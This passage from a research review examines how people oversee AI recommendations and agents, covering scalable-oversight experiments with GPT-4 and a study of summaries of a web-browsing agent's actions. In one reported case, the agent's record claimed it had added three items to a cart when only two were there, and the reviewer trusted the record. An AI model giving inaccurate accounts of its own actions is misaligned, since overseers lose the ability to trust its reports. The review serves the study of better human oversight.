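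Reading less is also safe only if the ranking is good. For 63% of claims, the model's ranking gave readers enough evidence as early as possible, but it did worse when a claim needed three or more sentences of evidence. Alt and colleagues leave the question of conflicting evidence to future work. If a system put the evidence for its own answer first, a reader who stopped early might miss the evidence against it.

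### Withholding the recommendation

A system can also help people examine the evidence without telling them what to conclude. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared this "hypothesis-driven" help with ordinary recommendations. In their experiment, 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no AI help, and others saw a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, either alone or with extra information. Another group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but received no recommendation.

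People with only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision, while those with the hypothesis-driven help took 48.5. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how well they told real themes from false ones (d′).

However, the criterion, which measures how readily people say "yes", did differ. People without AI had a criterion of about 1.16, so they leaned strongly towards saying the theme was absent. It was 0.19 lower with a recommendation and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. With the hypothesis-driven help, it was only 0.09 lower, which could have been due to chance. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a "hidden bias", because people need less evidence before they say a theme is present.

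Suppose d′ were 1.5, an invented figure. With a criterion of 1.16, people would recognise about 34 of every 100 real themes and accept three of every 100 false ones. If the criterion fell by 0.19, they would recognise 41 and accept four. The recommendation would produce slightly more commission errors and considerably fewer omission errors. That might be worse when the "theme" is a criminal suspect, as in the researchers' opening example, but probably better when the theme is a treatable cancer.

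The evidence that hypothesis-driven help avoids this shift is also weaker than it seems. The researchers compared each group's criterion with that of people who had no AI. The recommendation group differed significantly and the hypothesis-driven group did not, but their criteria were only 0.10 apart. Each comparison had a standard error of 0.06, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

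### Arguments for both answers and guided research

People might catch more errors if something prompted them to consider that the AI could be wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two ways of doing this. Their work is part of research on "scalable oversight", which aims to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In both studies, participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

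In the first study, 192 people answered difficult questions, each with two possible answers. They could discuss the questions with GPT-4, a language model that got 75% of them right on its own. Half of the people first had to read the model's arguments for both answers. This reduced commission errors by making them more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage.

The two results are compatible because the model was right on three quarters of the questions, so a loss in accuracy on those would cancel out a gain three times as large on the rest. For example, if reading both arguments raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when the model was wrong, a drop of four points when it was right would remove the benefit. Accuracy could drop in those cases because a convincing argument for the wrong answer can make reviewers doubt the right one.

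In the second study, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and searched online to check them. Half also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to research its claims, but the guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Because they had looked at outside evidence, a failure to check can't fully explain their misplaced confidence. They may have searched for support for the answer they had just read, or found pages that were accurate but didn't address the error.

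Asking the model more questions may not help either. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On factual questions, those who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to be right, though they may have asked more about the harder questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the original success came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy would no longer improve on the model's answers if the model could correctly answer every question its users could.

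### Summarising what an agent did

Reviewers have much more to check when an AI agent carries out a task over many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on a web-browsing agent that records its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visited.

In the first study, people supervised the agent on three tasks and could step in at any time. The result was still wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list tuna appetisers from a cookery site and ten of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. One participant who had ordered side dishes read in the record that the agent had added three items to the shopping cart. The participant believed this and did not check the cart in the browser, which showed only two.

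People found the records long and repetitive, so in the second study the researchers tested three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, an answer linked to its sources, and a list of the task's requirements showing how the agent had handled each one. People found the most errors with the list of requirements and the fewest with the flowchart. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow, but a reasonable process can still go wrong at a single step.

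The researchers then built a new interface around the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. In the third study, they measured its effects with Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations.

| Outcome with the new interface | Effect (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when people missed an error | 0.85 |

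People found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Faster checking is useful in itself, but the extra confidence could make people less likely to look again. The study had only 12 participants, so it can't rule out a worthwhile improvement or a small loss in accuracy.

The interface mostly addressed commission errors, since the task was to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. A summary that exposes omission errors is harder to design. In the tuna task, the agent often failed to scroll through the appetiser section, so its record didn't include the recipes it missed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that reviewers also need to know which sources the agent didn't investigate and what it looked for but couldn't find.

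### What the changes cost

Catching more targets can mean many more false alarms, especially when targets are rare. Suppose the rates in Kunar's first experiment applied to 1,000 mammograms, 100 of them with cancer. Reviewers who saw the boxes immediately would find six more cancers than those who saw them on request, but they would also raise 117 more false alarms, about 20 for each extra cancer. If only seven of the 1,000 had cancer, there would be about 300 more false alarms for each extra cancer found. Radiologists have different error rates from untrained volunteers, but they face the same problem when cancer is rare.

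A change that protects people from wrong recommendations can also make them worse at using correct ones. When Kunar delayed the boxes, people missed more of the correctly boxed cancers, which added three missed cancers in every 100. The delay prevented more misses than that on cancers with misplaced boxes, but a better system would misplace fewer boxes. If it boxed 90 of every 100 cancers correctly and misplaced the box for five, the same 5-percentage-point rise in the miss rate for correctly boxed cancers would add 4.5 missed cancers. The delay would then have to prevent misses on nearly all of the five cancers with misplaced boxes to keep the total from rising.

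Showing the boxes later or giving people a strong warning helped with wrong boxes, but neither made cancers without a box easier to find. A warning that the boxes are often wrong gives people a reason to doubt a box, but perhaps not to search an image without one. Leaving out the "Cancer Absent" message is the most promising of these changes for reducing omission errors, though Patterson and Kunar tested it only on volunteers and at a much higher cancer rate than in routine screening.

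Someone working at the speeds Benk and Miller recorded could make about 125 decisions an hour with recommendations but only 74 with hypothesis-driven help, with no clear difference in accuracy. An organisation mainly concerned about omission errors might do better to keep the faster method and spend the time saved checking a random sample of the items the system had ranked low.
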